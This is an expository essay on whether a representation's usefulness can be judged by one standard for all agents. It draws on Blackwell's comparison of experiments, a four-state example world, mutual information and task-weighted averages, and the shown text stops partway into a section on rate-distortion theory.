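# Useful Representation: Whether One Standard Fits All Agents, and What That Means for Comparing Them

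## Agents, percepts and representations

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. It never has access to all of its surroundings, and works instead with an internal state that changes with some features of them but not others. The rule that maps the surroundings to that internal state is called a representation, or encoding. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists commonly add that a representation should be useful to the agent that has it. It is less clear that "useful" can mean the same thing for every agent. If it cannot, comparisons of intelligence between agents that represent the world differently need another basis.

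According to *Bees, flowers and UV*, bees and people are both sensitive to blue and green light, but bees also respond to ultraviolet, which people cannot see, while people respond more strongly to red. Most red flowers that bees pollinate reflect ultraviolet, and red flowers that birds pollinate often absorb it, so a bee can distinguish red flowers that may look alike to a person. Most bees have three types of colour receptor, with peak sensitivities at 340, 430 and 540 nanometres. According to *Why Are So Many Bird Flowers Red?*, a bee has to find a red flower among green leaves mainly by the difference in how strongly flower and leaf stimulate the 540-nanometre receptor, and in some light that difference is too small to detect. In experiments, bees trained to feed at artificial red flowers took longer to find them than bees trained on other colours. The bee is therefore better at sorting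 red flowers by pollinator and the person is better at spotting them among green leaves, so we can't say which perceives the flowers better without specifying a task.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave an early statement of this idea in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), where he used the German word *Umwelt* (environment) for the part of its surroundings that an animal perceives and acts on. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, then drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and feeds, but if she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. An earlier English version of the text, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, reports that once she has pierced a membrane she will drink any fluid behind it that is the right temperature, so she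 does not distinguish blood from warm water. This does her no harm on a mammal, because the warm fluid under the skin is blood.

Von Uexküll drew a stronger conclusion than most later theorists would. He called it an illusion that all creatures live in the same space and time, and he held that the surroundings in which an observer picks out the tick's environment are just the human environment. The models below nevertheless assume one set of world states for all agents, and the agents differ in which states they distinguish. His objection still has some force against how that set is chosen, because whoever defines it decides which differences between situations the model includes.

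### The agent-environment model

The standard way to describe an agent from the outside comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases its definition of intelligence on this description. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent responds with an action from a fixed list. A policy is the rule that determines the next action, or the probability of each action, from the full history of percepts and actions. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

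Legg and Hutter give the example of a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which succeeds half the time. In the formal version, the player observes only the number of heads, so "head then tail" and "tail then head" are the same percept. Legg and Hutter have therefore merged two states of the world before any agent acts. This merging does no harm here because the reward depends only on the number of heads.

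For a single decision, we can ignore the history and use simpler definitions. A world state is one way the agent's surroundings could be. A task, or decision problem, consists of a set of actions, a payoff for each action in each world state, and the probabilities of the states. Two people who agree on the states and their probabilities can still set different tasks by assigning different payoffs.

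Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open how an agent gets from percepts to actions. To discuss representations one has to look inside, and Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, do this for robots. They split the whole into an external system, which includes the robot's own body, and an internal one, and they run the two in a loop:

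- a sensor mapping *h* turns the world state *x* into a reading, *y = h(x)*;
- an update rule combines that reading with the previous internal state to give a new internal state;
- a policy picks an action from the new internal state;
- the action, together with the current world state, settles the next world state.

With the hardware fixed, they then ask how small the internal part can get before the robot fails at a given task. So their idea of a sufficient representation depends on the task from the start.

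The internal state in this loop depends on the world only through the readings, as *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) also stresses. If two world states produce the same reading, the agent cannot tell them apart from that reading alone. It may still tell them apart by remembering what came before, or by moving and taking another reading.

### Sensor, encoding and code

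Agents can differ at three places in this loop, and arguments about "different representations" often fail to specify which one they mean.

Agents can differ in what their sensors detect. Bees, for example, have an ultraviolet receptor. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) provides another small example. A touch sensor that measures only how far a wall compresses it reads zero both when it touches nothing and when it touches the wall without pressure. A robot with a contact detector at the tip of the same sensor can tell the two situations apart.

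Agents can also differ in which of the admitted distinctions their encoding keeps. The mantis shrimp has 12 types of colour receptor, while most animals have between two and four. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* concludes that the animal most likely does not construct the full colour space that twelve receptors allow, because no known colour task in nature requires such fine discrimination. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* states that having more than four receptor types improves discrimination very little, and that the purpose of the twelve is unclear. Both judgements rest on incomplete evidence, but they are enough to show that a list of sensors is a poor guide to which distinctions an animal keeps.

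Finally, two agents can keep exactly the same distinctions but encode them differently. For example, one thermostat stores the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

Agents that draw the same distinctions but encode them differently can in principle do equally well, while an agent that misses a distinction can do much worse. Tiwari and colleagues treat a sensor as a way of dividing world states into groups, where each group contains the states that give the same reading. If sensor 1 divides the states at least as finely as sensor 2, then some function *g* turns every reading of sensor 1 into the reading that sensor 2 would have given, *h₂(x) = g(h₁(x))*, so sensor 1 can simulate sensor 2. If the groups are identical, each sensor can simulate the other. For example, a touch strip that reports which of its ten segments are in contact can simulate a bumper that reports only contact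 or no contact, but the bumper cannot simulate the strip because its readings do not show where the contact is.

The same reasoning applies to representations. Suppose two agents sort the world states into the same groups but name the groups differently. Either agent can use any action rule that works for the other by first translating the names, so it will take the same action in every world state and get the same payoff on every task. If one agent instead merges two states that the other keeps apart, it must respond the same way in both, whatever rule it follows. The agent loses no payoff by merging them if the task rewards the same action in both states, but if the task calls for different actions, it must lose some in at least one of them. A representation is a refinement of another if it keeps every distinction the other makes, and perhaps adds more.

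The argument about renaming depends on two conditions. The first is that something actually performs the translation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes people who put on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye. Their visual states carry as much information about the scene as before, but at first they reach to the wrong side because the rest of the system still uses the old code. The second condition is that translation takes little computation. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing, so the review distinguishes useful information from usable format. Theorists who treat all codes as equal assume an agent that can compute any translation without using any resources. That assumption is reasonable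 for isolating the effect of lost distinctions, but it describes actual brains and programs poorly.

It can take some care to tell a change of code from a merger. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, describes two observers waiting for an object that moves at constant speed towards a hand-off point. Observer A stores estimates of the remaining distance and the speed, while observer B stores only an estimate of the time left. B's representation merges cases that A's distinguishes. For example, an object 10 metres away at 2 metres per second and an object 20 metres away at 4 metres per second both arrive in five seconds. A can compute the time by dividing distance by speed, but B cannot recover the distance and speed from the time. The time is enough for B to decide when to reach out, but B would also need the speed to decide how hard to brace.

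Mastrogiovanni is interested in how far the two observers need to agree. Each can convert its estimate into a predicted clock time for the hand-off, but suppose they can check only the difference between the two predictions. If both predictions are late by the same amount, the difference does not show it. Whether this shared error matters depends on the task, even when the observers, their representations and their evidence stay the same. If they only need to act at the same moment as each other, the error is harmless and they need no further information. If they must act at the moment the object really arrives, they can agree perfectly and both miss it, so they need exactly one further measurement that ties them to the outside event.

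### A world with four states

These distinctions are easiest to handle in a world small enough to write out in full. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, uses a world with four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4. The agent can take two actions, answering 0 or answering 1, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. There are three tasks: name the first digit, name the second digit, and say whether the two digits differ (1 for yes).

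| World state | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The choice of tasks is less arbitrary than it looks, because the tasks cover every evenly balanced yes-or-no question about this world. There are six ways to give the answer 1 to two of the four states and 0 to the other two, and they form three pairs that differ only by swapping the answers.

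A representation here is a grouping of the four states. There are 15 groupings: one with a single category, seven with two categories, six with three, and one that keeps all four states apart. One of the three-category groupings puts 00 and 10 in category A, 01 in B and 11 in C. An agent with this representation registers A, B or C, and its action rule assigns an answer to each letter. It must therefore give the same answer in 00 and 10, which suits the second-digit task, where the correct answer is 0 in both states, but guarantees a mistake on the first-digit task, where the correct answers differ. Renaming the categories C, A and B would change nothing if the action rule changed to match, and Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues count the renamed version as the same representation.

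The model also separates the sensor from the encoding. A filter first determines which states reach the agent as different inputs. The representation may merge those inputs further, but it cannot distinguish states that the filter has merged. For example, if the filter merges 00 and 01, the representation must also treat them as the same. The number of categories the agent has room for further limits the distinctions it can represent. The model omits noise, memory and any effort in reading the code, leaving only the effect of keeping or dropping distinctions.

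### Three claims about usefulness and comparison

The bee, the tick and the four-state world all invite the thought that usefulness is relative to the agent. That thought can harden into at least three different claims:

- No representation is best for every agent.
- No single number measures the usefulness of a representation for every agent.
- No ranking of agents is independent of how those agents represent the world.

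The claim that no representation is best for every agent applies only to agents with limits, such as too few categories, sensors that merge states, or a penalty for each distinction. In the four-state world, an agent with room for four categories can keep every state apart and answer every question correctly. If distinctions carry no penalty, keeping all of them is never a mistake. Every physical agent, however, has at least one limit of this kind.

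The claim that no single number measures usefulness for every agent is logically weaker than the claim that no representation is best for every agent. Suppose one representation had a higher number than another exactly when it was more useful, whichever agent used it. Then, among finitely many representations, the one with the highest number would be best for every agent. So if no representation is best for every agent, no such number exists. The reverse does not follow, because agents might all agree that the representation that keeps everything is best and still disagree about the order of the others, which would rule out such a number.

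Neither claim implies the one about ranking agents. Both concern representations, and we can rank agents by what they do without any view on what goes on inside them. Suppose two agents with different groupings play the four-state game, and a scorer gives the three tasks equal weight and counts correct answers. She needs the table above and a record of each agent's answers, but not the agents' categories or their names for them. The agents' representations affect their scores, but she can use the same scoring method whatever those representations are. The ranking does depend on the choice of tasks and weights. A scorer who cares only about the first digit may get a different order, as anyone who accepts that no grouping serves every task should expect.

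Showing that no ranking of agents is independent of representation requires showing that the scorer's own choices, both of task weights and of test format, depend on a representation. Equal weights are easy to state for three tasks, but a measure of general intelligence has to cover infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter weight these by how simple they are to describe, which requires a language to describe them in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the resulting scores depend heavily on that language. However, the language is the scorer's, so their result is not yet a claim about how the agents themselves encode the world. The test also has to reach each agent as percepts in some particular format, so an agent may fail because it cannot read the question rather than because it cannot do the task.

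## Why no ranking of representations holds for every task

To compare representations across tasks, we need a measure of how useful a representation is for a single task. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) uses the standard measure from decision theory. A signal is a variable that depends on the world state, perhaps with some noise, and its usefulness for a task is the highest expected payoff an agent can get by basing its action on the signal. A representation that groups world states into categories is a signal without noise, because the state alone determines the category.

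Write *p(x)* for the probability of state *x*, *K(s|x)* for the probability that signal *K* takes the value *s* in that state, and *u(a, x)* for the payoff of action *a*. The value of the signal for the task is then

*V(K) = Σₛ maxₐ Σₓ p(x) K(s|x) u(a, x)*

For each signal value, the agent picks the action that scores highest on average over the states that could have produced it, and the formula adds up the results. In the four-state world, an agent that groups states by their first digit scores 1 at naming that digit. It scores 1/2 at naming the second digit, because the two states in each category have different second digits and the agent can only guess.

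Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, subtracts from each signal's value the payoff the agent could get without any signal. For a given task, this lowers every signal's value by the same amount, so the ranking of signals stays the same.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) point out in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that the value of information depends on the information itself, the prior probabilities and the decision problem together. They also prove that information has positive value only if it can change what the agent does. In their two-state example, one of the three useful actions pays 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, a safe action pays 2 in both, and the third pays 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The safe action is optimal as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If an agent starts at even odds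 and a signal never moves its belief out of that range, the signal has no value for this task, although the agent learns something from it.

One of Liang's exercises illustrates a similar point with two readings of the same instrument. There are two equally likely states, each reading is right with probability 3/4, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 for naming the state correctly. With one reading, its expected payoff is 3/4. A second independent reading doesn't improve this, because when the readings agree the agent would have given the same answer anyway, and when they disagree it has to guess. If a third action with a certain payoff of 0.8 is available, an agent with one reading takes it, because it is never more than 75% sure of the state. With two readings, the agent is 90% sure whenever they agree, so it names the state in those cases and takes the third action otherwise, which raises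 its expected payoff from 0.8 to about 0.86.

### Blackwell's theorem

Two readings are still never worse than one, whatever the task, because the agent can ignore the second. The general form of this idea is garbling. A signal *M* is a garbling of *K* if someone who sees only the value of *K* could produce *M* from it, by merging values or adding noise, without looking at the world again. In symbols, there are probabilities *G(t|s)*, the same in every world state, such that

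*M(t|x) = Σₛ G(t|s) K(s|x)*

The touch strip and the bumper in the previous section were a noiseless example of this, because the bumper's reading is a function of the strip's.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that *K* is at least as useful as *M* for every task exactly when *M* is a garbling of *K*. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never more useful, but could prove the converse only for two world states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes that restriction.

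The easy direction has a short proof. Suppose *M* is a garbling of *K*, and let *b* be the best action rule for an agent that sees *M*. An agent that sees *K* can imitate the first agent. When the value of *K* is *s*, it draws a value *t* with probability *G(t|s)* and takes the action *b(t)*. In each state *x* it draws *t* with overall probability *M(t|x)*, as if it had seen *M*, so its expected payoff is also *V(M)*. This random procedure is a mixture of fixed rules, and at least one of them must do at least as well as the mixture. So *V(K) ≥ V(M)* for any task.

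For the hard direction, suppose *M* is not a garbling of *K*. We have to find a task on which *M* is strictly better. Liang gives a short proof, which she bases on one by the economist Henrique de Oliveira:

1. Let the actions be the possible values of *M*. An agent that sees *M* can simply take the action with the same name as the value it sees. Its probability of each action in each state is then given by the table *M(t|x)*.
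2. Collect every such table that an agent seeing *K* could achieve with some rule, random rules included. *M* is not in this collection, because if it were, the rule that achieved it would be a garbling that turns *K* into *M*.
3. The collection is closed and convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable tables is achievable too. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat surface then separates *M* from the whole collection. So there are weights, one for each action in each state, that give *M* a higher total than any table in the collection.
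4. Use the weights as payoffs and make all states equally likely. On this task the agent that sees *M* earns more than any agent that sees *K* can.

For noiseless groupings of states, the Blackwell order is the same as refinement, and showing this requires no geometry. If one grouping refines another, the coarser is a garbling of the finer, because it can be produced by merging the finer one's categories. If the first grouping does not refine the second, it merges some pair of states that the second keeps apart, so the second does better on a task that rewards only telling those two states apart.

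### Pairs that change places

The theorem does not guarantee that one of any two signals is a garbling of the other, and often neither is. The table gives the best attainable scores that Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues calculated for some groupings of the world's four states.

| Grouping | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By first digit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| By second digit | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
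| By whether the digits differ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 against the rest | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 00 with 01, the others apart | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| All four apart | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping by first digit is better for the first task, and grouping by second digit for the second. Neither grouping is a garbling of the other. An agent that groups by first digit is in the same internal state in 00 and 01, so adding noise to that state can't distinguish the two, as grouping by second digit does.

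The 15 groupings form 105 pairs, and in 60 of them neither grouping refines the other. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared the other 45 pairs on all three tasks. The finer grouping scored higher in 90 of the 135 comparisons and the same in the rest. The 60 pairs without a refinement have no fixed order, though some have equal scores in the table. For example, the grouping that sets 11 apart and the one that sets 10 apart both score 3/4 on every task, but the first is better for answering "is it 11?" and the second for answering "is it 10?" The three tasks don't include these questions because their yes and no answers are not evenly balanced.

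Which of two noisy signals is better can also depend on the task. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example with three states, which we can take to be equally likely. Half the time, an agent with signal *K* learns the exact state, and the other half it learns nothing. An agent with signal *M* never learns the exact state but can always rule out one of the two wrong ones. If the task is to name the state, *K* is better, with a success rate of 2/3 against 1/2. But *M* is better if the task is to avoid the true state, where the agent must pick one of the three states and earns 1 for a wrong one but loses 5 for the true one. With *M* it always earns 1, by picking the state it has ruled out. With *K* it earns 0 on average (the paper prints −2, but the payoffs it lists give 0). Bertschinger and Rauh also show that *K* is at least as good as *M* on every task with only two actions, so a tester who asked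 only yes-or-no questions would never find a case where *M* is better.

A good signal does not always rank above a very poor one. Blackwell's 1951 paper describes a gauge that reads "high" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. Any two-valued garbling of that gauge must have a middle probability exactly halfway between the outer two. A much noisier gauge, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, fails this condition, so some task must favour it. One such task, with equally likely states, is an optional bet that wins 1 in the first and third states and loses 2 in the second. After either reading of the good gauge, the bet's expected gain is exactly zero. An agent with the noisy gauge can bet only on "high" and gain about 0.03 on average. The gain is tiny and the bet is contrived, but they are enough to prevent either gauge from ranking above the other. Blackwell notes that an arbitrarily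 small change in a signal's probabilities can make two signals unrankable in this way.

The order still settles some practical choices. In the same paper, Blackwell considers a statistician who knows how common two characteristics are in a population and wants to know whether they occur independently or together at some other known rate. She can sample people with the first characteristic, people without it, people with the second, or people without the second. Blackwell found that sampling from the rarest of these four groups is the most informative, whatever she will do with the answer, and sampling from everyone outside that group is the least. The other two groups are, in general, "not comparable".

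### Combining two representations

Two agents that need different distinctions might compromise on the least informative signal that is at least as useful as each of their own signals for every task. Mathematicians call this signal the least upper bound of the two. An order in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

Noiseless groupings do form a lattice. The least upper bound of two groupings is their coarsest common refinement, which keeps apart any two states that either grouping keeps apart. For the first-digit and second-digit groupings, it keeps all four states apart. Liang uses the same pair to illustrate pooling. An agent with either grouping alone can only guess whether the two digits differ, but two agents, one with each grouping, can be certain if they share what they know. The common refinement is still the least upper bound when noisy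 signals are allowed. If a signal is at least as useful as both groupings for every task, an agent that sees it can work out the state's category in each grouping with certainty, and so its category in the common refinement.

Bertschinger and Rauh prove that, with noisy signals, least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds always exist when there are two world states but may not exist when there are three or more. For each signal, they take every yes-or-no rule an agent could follow and record the probability of a "yes" in each state. With three states, each rule is a point in a cube, and the points for one signal fill a solid called a zonotope. If one signal is a garbling of another, its zonotope lies inside the other's.

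They then give two signals, each with three values, whose solids overlap in a shape with triangular faces. These signals have no greatest lower bound. Such a bound would be a garbling of both signals, so its solid would have to lie inside the overlap. But every point in the overlap corresponds to a two-valued signal that is also a garbling of both, and the bound would have to be at least as useful as each of those, so its solid would have to contain the whole overlap. The solid would therefore be the overlap itself, which is impossible because every face of a zonotope is a zonotope, and a triangle is not one. By a similar argument, the two-valued signals at the corners of the overlap have no least upper bound. Both original signals are upper bounds for them, and a least upper bound would again have the overlap as its solid.

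*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) helps explain the difference noise makes. An agent that sees two noisy signals together does at least as well as with either one, but how much better it does depends on how often both are wrong at the same time, which can't be determined from separate descriptions of the signals. With two states, one combined signal is the least useful for every task, but with three or more, the least useful combination typically depends on the task. Groupings can combine in only one way, because the state determines both categories. So for noisy signals, even the smallest adequate compromise can depend on the task.

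### The argument and its premises

We can now state the case against a universal standard:

1. A representation is useful to an agent to the extent that it has value for the agent's task.
2. Agents differ in their tasks.
3. For some pairs of representations, one has the higher value for some tasks and the other has the higher value for others.
4. Therefore no complete ranking of representations puts the more useful one first for every agent.

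The argument applies only to complete rankings, which order every pair of representations. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered can be right for every agent, as the Blackwell order is. Scoring representations with a single number always gives a complete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. So if the argument works, no single number measures usefulness for every agent, which was the second of the three claims in the previous section.

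The arithmetic in the table above is enough to prove premise 3. But there is a gap between premises 2 and 3, because agents may differ in their tasks without differing in a way that reverses the order of any pair of representations they could actually choose between. For example, perhaps no agent has ever faced the bet that favoured the noisy gauge. So the argument needs a slightly stronger second premise, that some agents have tasks that rank some available pair of representations in opposite orders. The bee example makes this plausible, because sorting red flowers by pollinator and finding them among leaves call for different receptors.

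A task is made up of an agent's actions, payoffs and probabilities, so agents can have different tasks even if their goals are described the same way, such as survival and reproduction for animals or collecting reward for artificial agents. For example, a tick can treat blood and warm water as interchangeable in the situations it meets, but an animal that often met both could not.

Even two agents with the same actions and payoffs can rank representations differently if the states occur with different probabilities in their habitats. Suppose both earn 1 for naming the exact state in the four-state world. In the first agent's habitat, 00 and 10 each occur 45% of the time and the other two states 5% each, so grouping by first digit scores 0.9 and grouping by second digit scores 0.5. In the second agent's habitat, 00 and 01 are the common states, and the two scores swap. This illustrates a step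 in Bertschinger and Rauh's proof, which shows that one can always replace a change in the probabilities with a change in the payoffs.

A critic is most likely to reject Premise 1, since we sometimes want to know things we have no use for. In a blog post, Pruss (2025) compares experiments on this purely epistemic basis, using scoring rules, which grade a person's stated probabilities against the truth. A scoring rule is proper if a person can expect the best grade by stating the probabilities she really holds. Pruss asks when one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule, and his answer leads back to Blackwell's condition. So judging experiments by accuracy of belief instead of payoffs gives the same kind of incomplete order. A critic can complete it by choosing one scoring rule, but she must then defend that choice to people who would grade errors differently,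 just as she would have to defend a choice of task.

Premise 1 also leaves out how hard a signal is to use. Including that difficulty would hardly help the case for a universal standard, because agents also differ in what they can compute.

### The objection from full information

One can accept all three premises and still raise a stronger objection, which is that the Blackwell order has a top. An agent that knows the exact world state can produce any other signal about that state by adding noise, so every signal is, as Liang notes, a garbling of full information. Full information is then the best representation for every task, and "more distinctions are never worse" looks like the universal standard that the argument was supposed to exclude.

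This is mathematically correct but of little help to an agent that cannot have full information. An agent in the four-state world with room for only two categories has seven groupings to choose from, none of which refines another. Three are each perfect for one task and no better than guessing for the other two. The other four, which set one state apart from the rest, score 3/4 on every task. An agent that only ever has to name the first digit should group by first digit. An agent that faces the three tasks equally often, and knows each time which one it faces, averages 2/3 with that grouping and 3/4 with one that sets a single state apart, so it should choose the latter even though it is not perfect for any task. A third category helps, but the best grouping still depends on the task, because each of the six three-category groupings is perfect for one task and scores 3/4 on the others.

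Cost has a similar effect even when the agent has room for every distinction. Economists usually write the agent's problem as the expected payoff minus the cost of acquiring the signal. Suppose each category beyond the first costs 0.05, as in one of the price schemes that Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues examine. An agent that names only first digits nets 0.95 with two categories and 0.85 with four, so it should drop distinctions. An agent that faces all three tasks equally nets 0.85 with four categories and at most about 0.73 with fewer, so it should keep them all. The two agents should therefore choose different representations even though they face the same costs. If each additional category costs more than 1/8, the second agent should also drop distinctions.

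In the theorem, "more distinctions" refers to refinements, and a representation with more categories is not necessarily a refinement of one with fewer. An agent using the three-category grouping that puts 00 with 10 names the first digit correctly only three times in four, although two categories, one for each first digit, would be enough to get it right every time. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared groupings with different numbers of categories and found that in 12 of 207 comparisons, the grouping with fewer categories was perfect and the one with more was not.

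Full information is also relative to a list of states. If each of the four states turned out to have two versions with different payoffs, an agent that distinguished only the original four would miss differences that affect its payoff. Von Uexküll's worry about who draws up the list applies here.

The objection does establish a standard that holds for every task. If one representation refines another and requires no more resources, any agent that can use it has reason to prefer it, or at least no reason not to. In the four-state world, this standard is enough to rank 45 of the 105 pairs. Defenders of the objection might rank the remaining pairs by how close each representation comes to full information, but they would need a measure of closeness, such as the mutual information between the representation and the world state, and any such measure brings its own assumptions.

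### Agents that do not make the best use of a signal

Everything so far assumes an agent that makes the best possible response to each signal value. De Lara and Gossner note that the value of information is never negative for such an agent. Real agents often respond less well, sometimes for ordinary reasons.

An agent that distinguishes every state can still score poorly if it has the wrong rule for the task. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues gave an agent that distinguishes all four states the best rule for one task, then scored it on another without letting it adjust. It fell short of the best score in all six combinations of tasks. For example, if it answers with the first digit when the task is to name the second, it is right only half the time. An agent with just two categories, grouped by second digit, would do much better with the right rule.

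An agent may also not know how likely each state is. Bertschinger and Rauh point out that it needs to know this, as well as how the signal depends on the state, to find the best action. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) drops the first requirement. Its agent considers every assignment of probabilities to the states that fits the frequencies of the signal's values, and picks the action that does best in the worst of those cases. If the signal is rich enough, in a precise mathematical sense, only one assignment fits. Otherwise many do. An agent with a coarse representation, such as one that groups states by first digit, cannot tell 00 from 01 when it acts. It also cannot learn which of the two is more common, because it can only find out how often the first digit is 0.

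Finally, an agent may understand each of its sources but not how they are related. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a health agency that must decide whether to treat a patient who is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 for Covid and −20 for flu. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and for fever these rates are reversed. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. The agency can guarantee an average of 8.5 if it treats everyone who coughs, and 6.5 if it treats everyone without fever. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule using both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5, and that here the only way to secure 8.5 is to ignore fever. This does not contradict Blackwell, since free access to the fever reading never lowers what the agency can guarantee. It doesn't raise the guarantee either, although an agency that knew how often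 the symptoms occur together might gain from the reading.

These cases weaken "more distinctions are never worse" as practical advice, because an agent that responds badly to an extra distinction can do worse with it. The argument against a universal standard is unaffected, because the reversal between grouping by first digit and grouping by second digit requires only an agent that can give a different answer for each category.

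## Single-number measures of usefulness and what each assumes

The Blackwell order leaves 60 of the 105 pairs of groupings in the four-state world unranked. Researchers in statistics, engineering and artificial intelligence have proposed standards that would rank such pairs, most of them by giving each representation a number. If the previous section's argument is right, no such number can match usefulness for every agent, so each standard must assume something about the task or the agent. This section identifies those assumptions, because a standard with a mild enough assumption could still suit most agents in practice.

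### Mutual information

The most obvious candidate is the amount of information a representation carries about the world. Entropy, *H(W) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*, measures in bits how uncertain an agent is about the world state. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy when the agent learns which category the state falls in:

*I(W;R) = H(W) − H(W|R)*

Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits. Grouping them by first digit always leaves two equally likely possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so this grouping carries 1 bit. The grouping that merges only 00 and 10 carries 1.5 bits on average, because half the time the agent learns the exact state and gains 2 bits, and half the time it is left with two possibilities and gains 1 bit.

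According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), the statistician Lindley applied mutual information to the comparison of experiments. Renaming the categories does not change mutual information, refining a representation never lowers it, and garbling a signal never raises it. It therefore never contradicts the Blackwell order on a pair that the order ranks.

The problem is with the other pairs. The 1-bit grouping identifies the first digit perfectly, while the 1.5-bit grouping allows only 75% accuracy, as the previous section showed. Only 0.5 of its 1.5 bits are about the first digit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues open their preprint with this example. They claim no new law, only a worked illustration of a distinction already made in earlier theory.

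We can use their table of groupings to count how often mutual information ranks two groupings wrongly. Comparing every pair of groupings that have different amounts of information, on each of the three tasks, gives 243 comparisons. The grouping with more information is more accurate in 138 of them, equally accurate in 69 and less accurate in 36. So in this small world mutual information is a fair rule of thumb, but it does not give the right order for every task.

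Mutual information does rank representations correctly for one task. Suppose the agent has to state a probability for each world state, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by stating its actual beliefs. Its expected payoff is then *−H(W)* without the representation and *−H(W|R)* with it. The difference, *I(W;R)*, is the value of the representation to this agent.

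Other payoffs lead to other measures. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* also recounts that DeGroot generalized entropy and mutual information by allowing any loss function in place of the logarithm. If the agent earns 1 for naming the exact state and 0 otherwise, for example, it can be right about one state in each category, so all seven two-category groupings score 1/2. But their mutual information differs. It is 1 bit for the groupings that split the states evenly and about 0.81 bits for those that set one state apart.

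### Average payoff over a set of tasks

If payoff is what matters, we could average it over many tasks. This respects the Blackwell order too, since a signal that is at least as good on every task is at least as good on average. But we then have to decide how much each task counts.

With room for two categories, an agent that sets 11 apart scores 3/4 on each of the three tasks, and one that groups by first digit scores 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Now give the first task weight *w* and split the rest equally between the others. The average for grouping by first digit is

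*w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/2 = (1 + w)/2*

and the average for setting 11 apart is 3/4 whatever the weights. Grouping by first digit is therefore better only if *w* is more than 1/2. Two theorists who agree on every score in the table can still disagree about which representation is better on average, if one of them thinks that the first task makes up 40% of the agent's life and the other thinks it makes up 60%. Weighting environments by their simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, is one way to fix the weights, but it is still a choice.

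This calculation uses the scores in the table of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues and assumes that the agent knows which task it faces and picks the best answers for it. In their own mixtures of tasks, the agent has to use one rule for all the tasks. With equal weights and a separate rule for each task, setting 11 apart averages 3/4 and grouping by first digit averages 2/3. With a single rule, an agent that sets 11 apart can do no better than answer 1 in state 11 and 0 elsewhere. It then scores 3/4 on each of the first two tasks but only 1/4 on the third, for an average of 7/12. An agent that groups by first digit still averages 2/3, which is now the higher score. The average therefore depends on whether the agent can tell its tasks apart, as well as on the weights.

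There is some evidence that the choice of weights can matter less than this example suggests. In reinforcement learning, an agent that uses successor features learns a fixed set of features in advance and later uses them to handle new rewards. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) compares three models of the later rewards: random rewards everywhere, a single random goal state, and a few random rewards and penalties in random states. Although these tasks are quite different, the same features are best on average for all three.

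This supports averaging, but the support would be stronger if the three models were not all meant to be agnostic, with no built-in preference for particular goals. A bee's tasks do favour particular goals. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) states the assumption behind the step that approximates a new reward by a combination of the features. This step is optimal on average if rewards follow a "white noise prior", which means roughly that the reward in one state gives no information about the reward in another. A different prior leads to a similar method with a different assumption about rewards.

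### Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck

Engineers who compress signals face a version of the same problem, because they have to decide what they can afford to lose. In rate-distortion theory, they first choose a distortion function *d*, which states how bad it is to replace one value with another. They then look for the representation that carries the fewest bits while keeping the average distortion within a limit *D*:

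*rate(D) = min I(W;R), over all representations R with average distortion of at most D*

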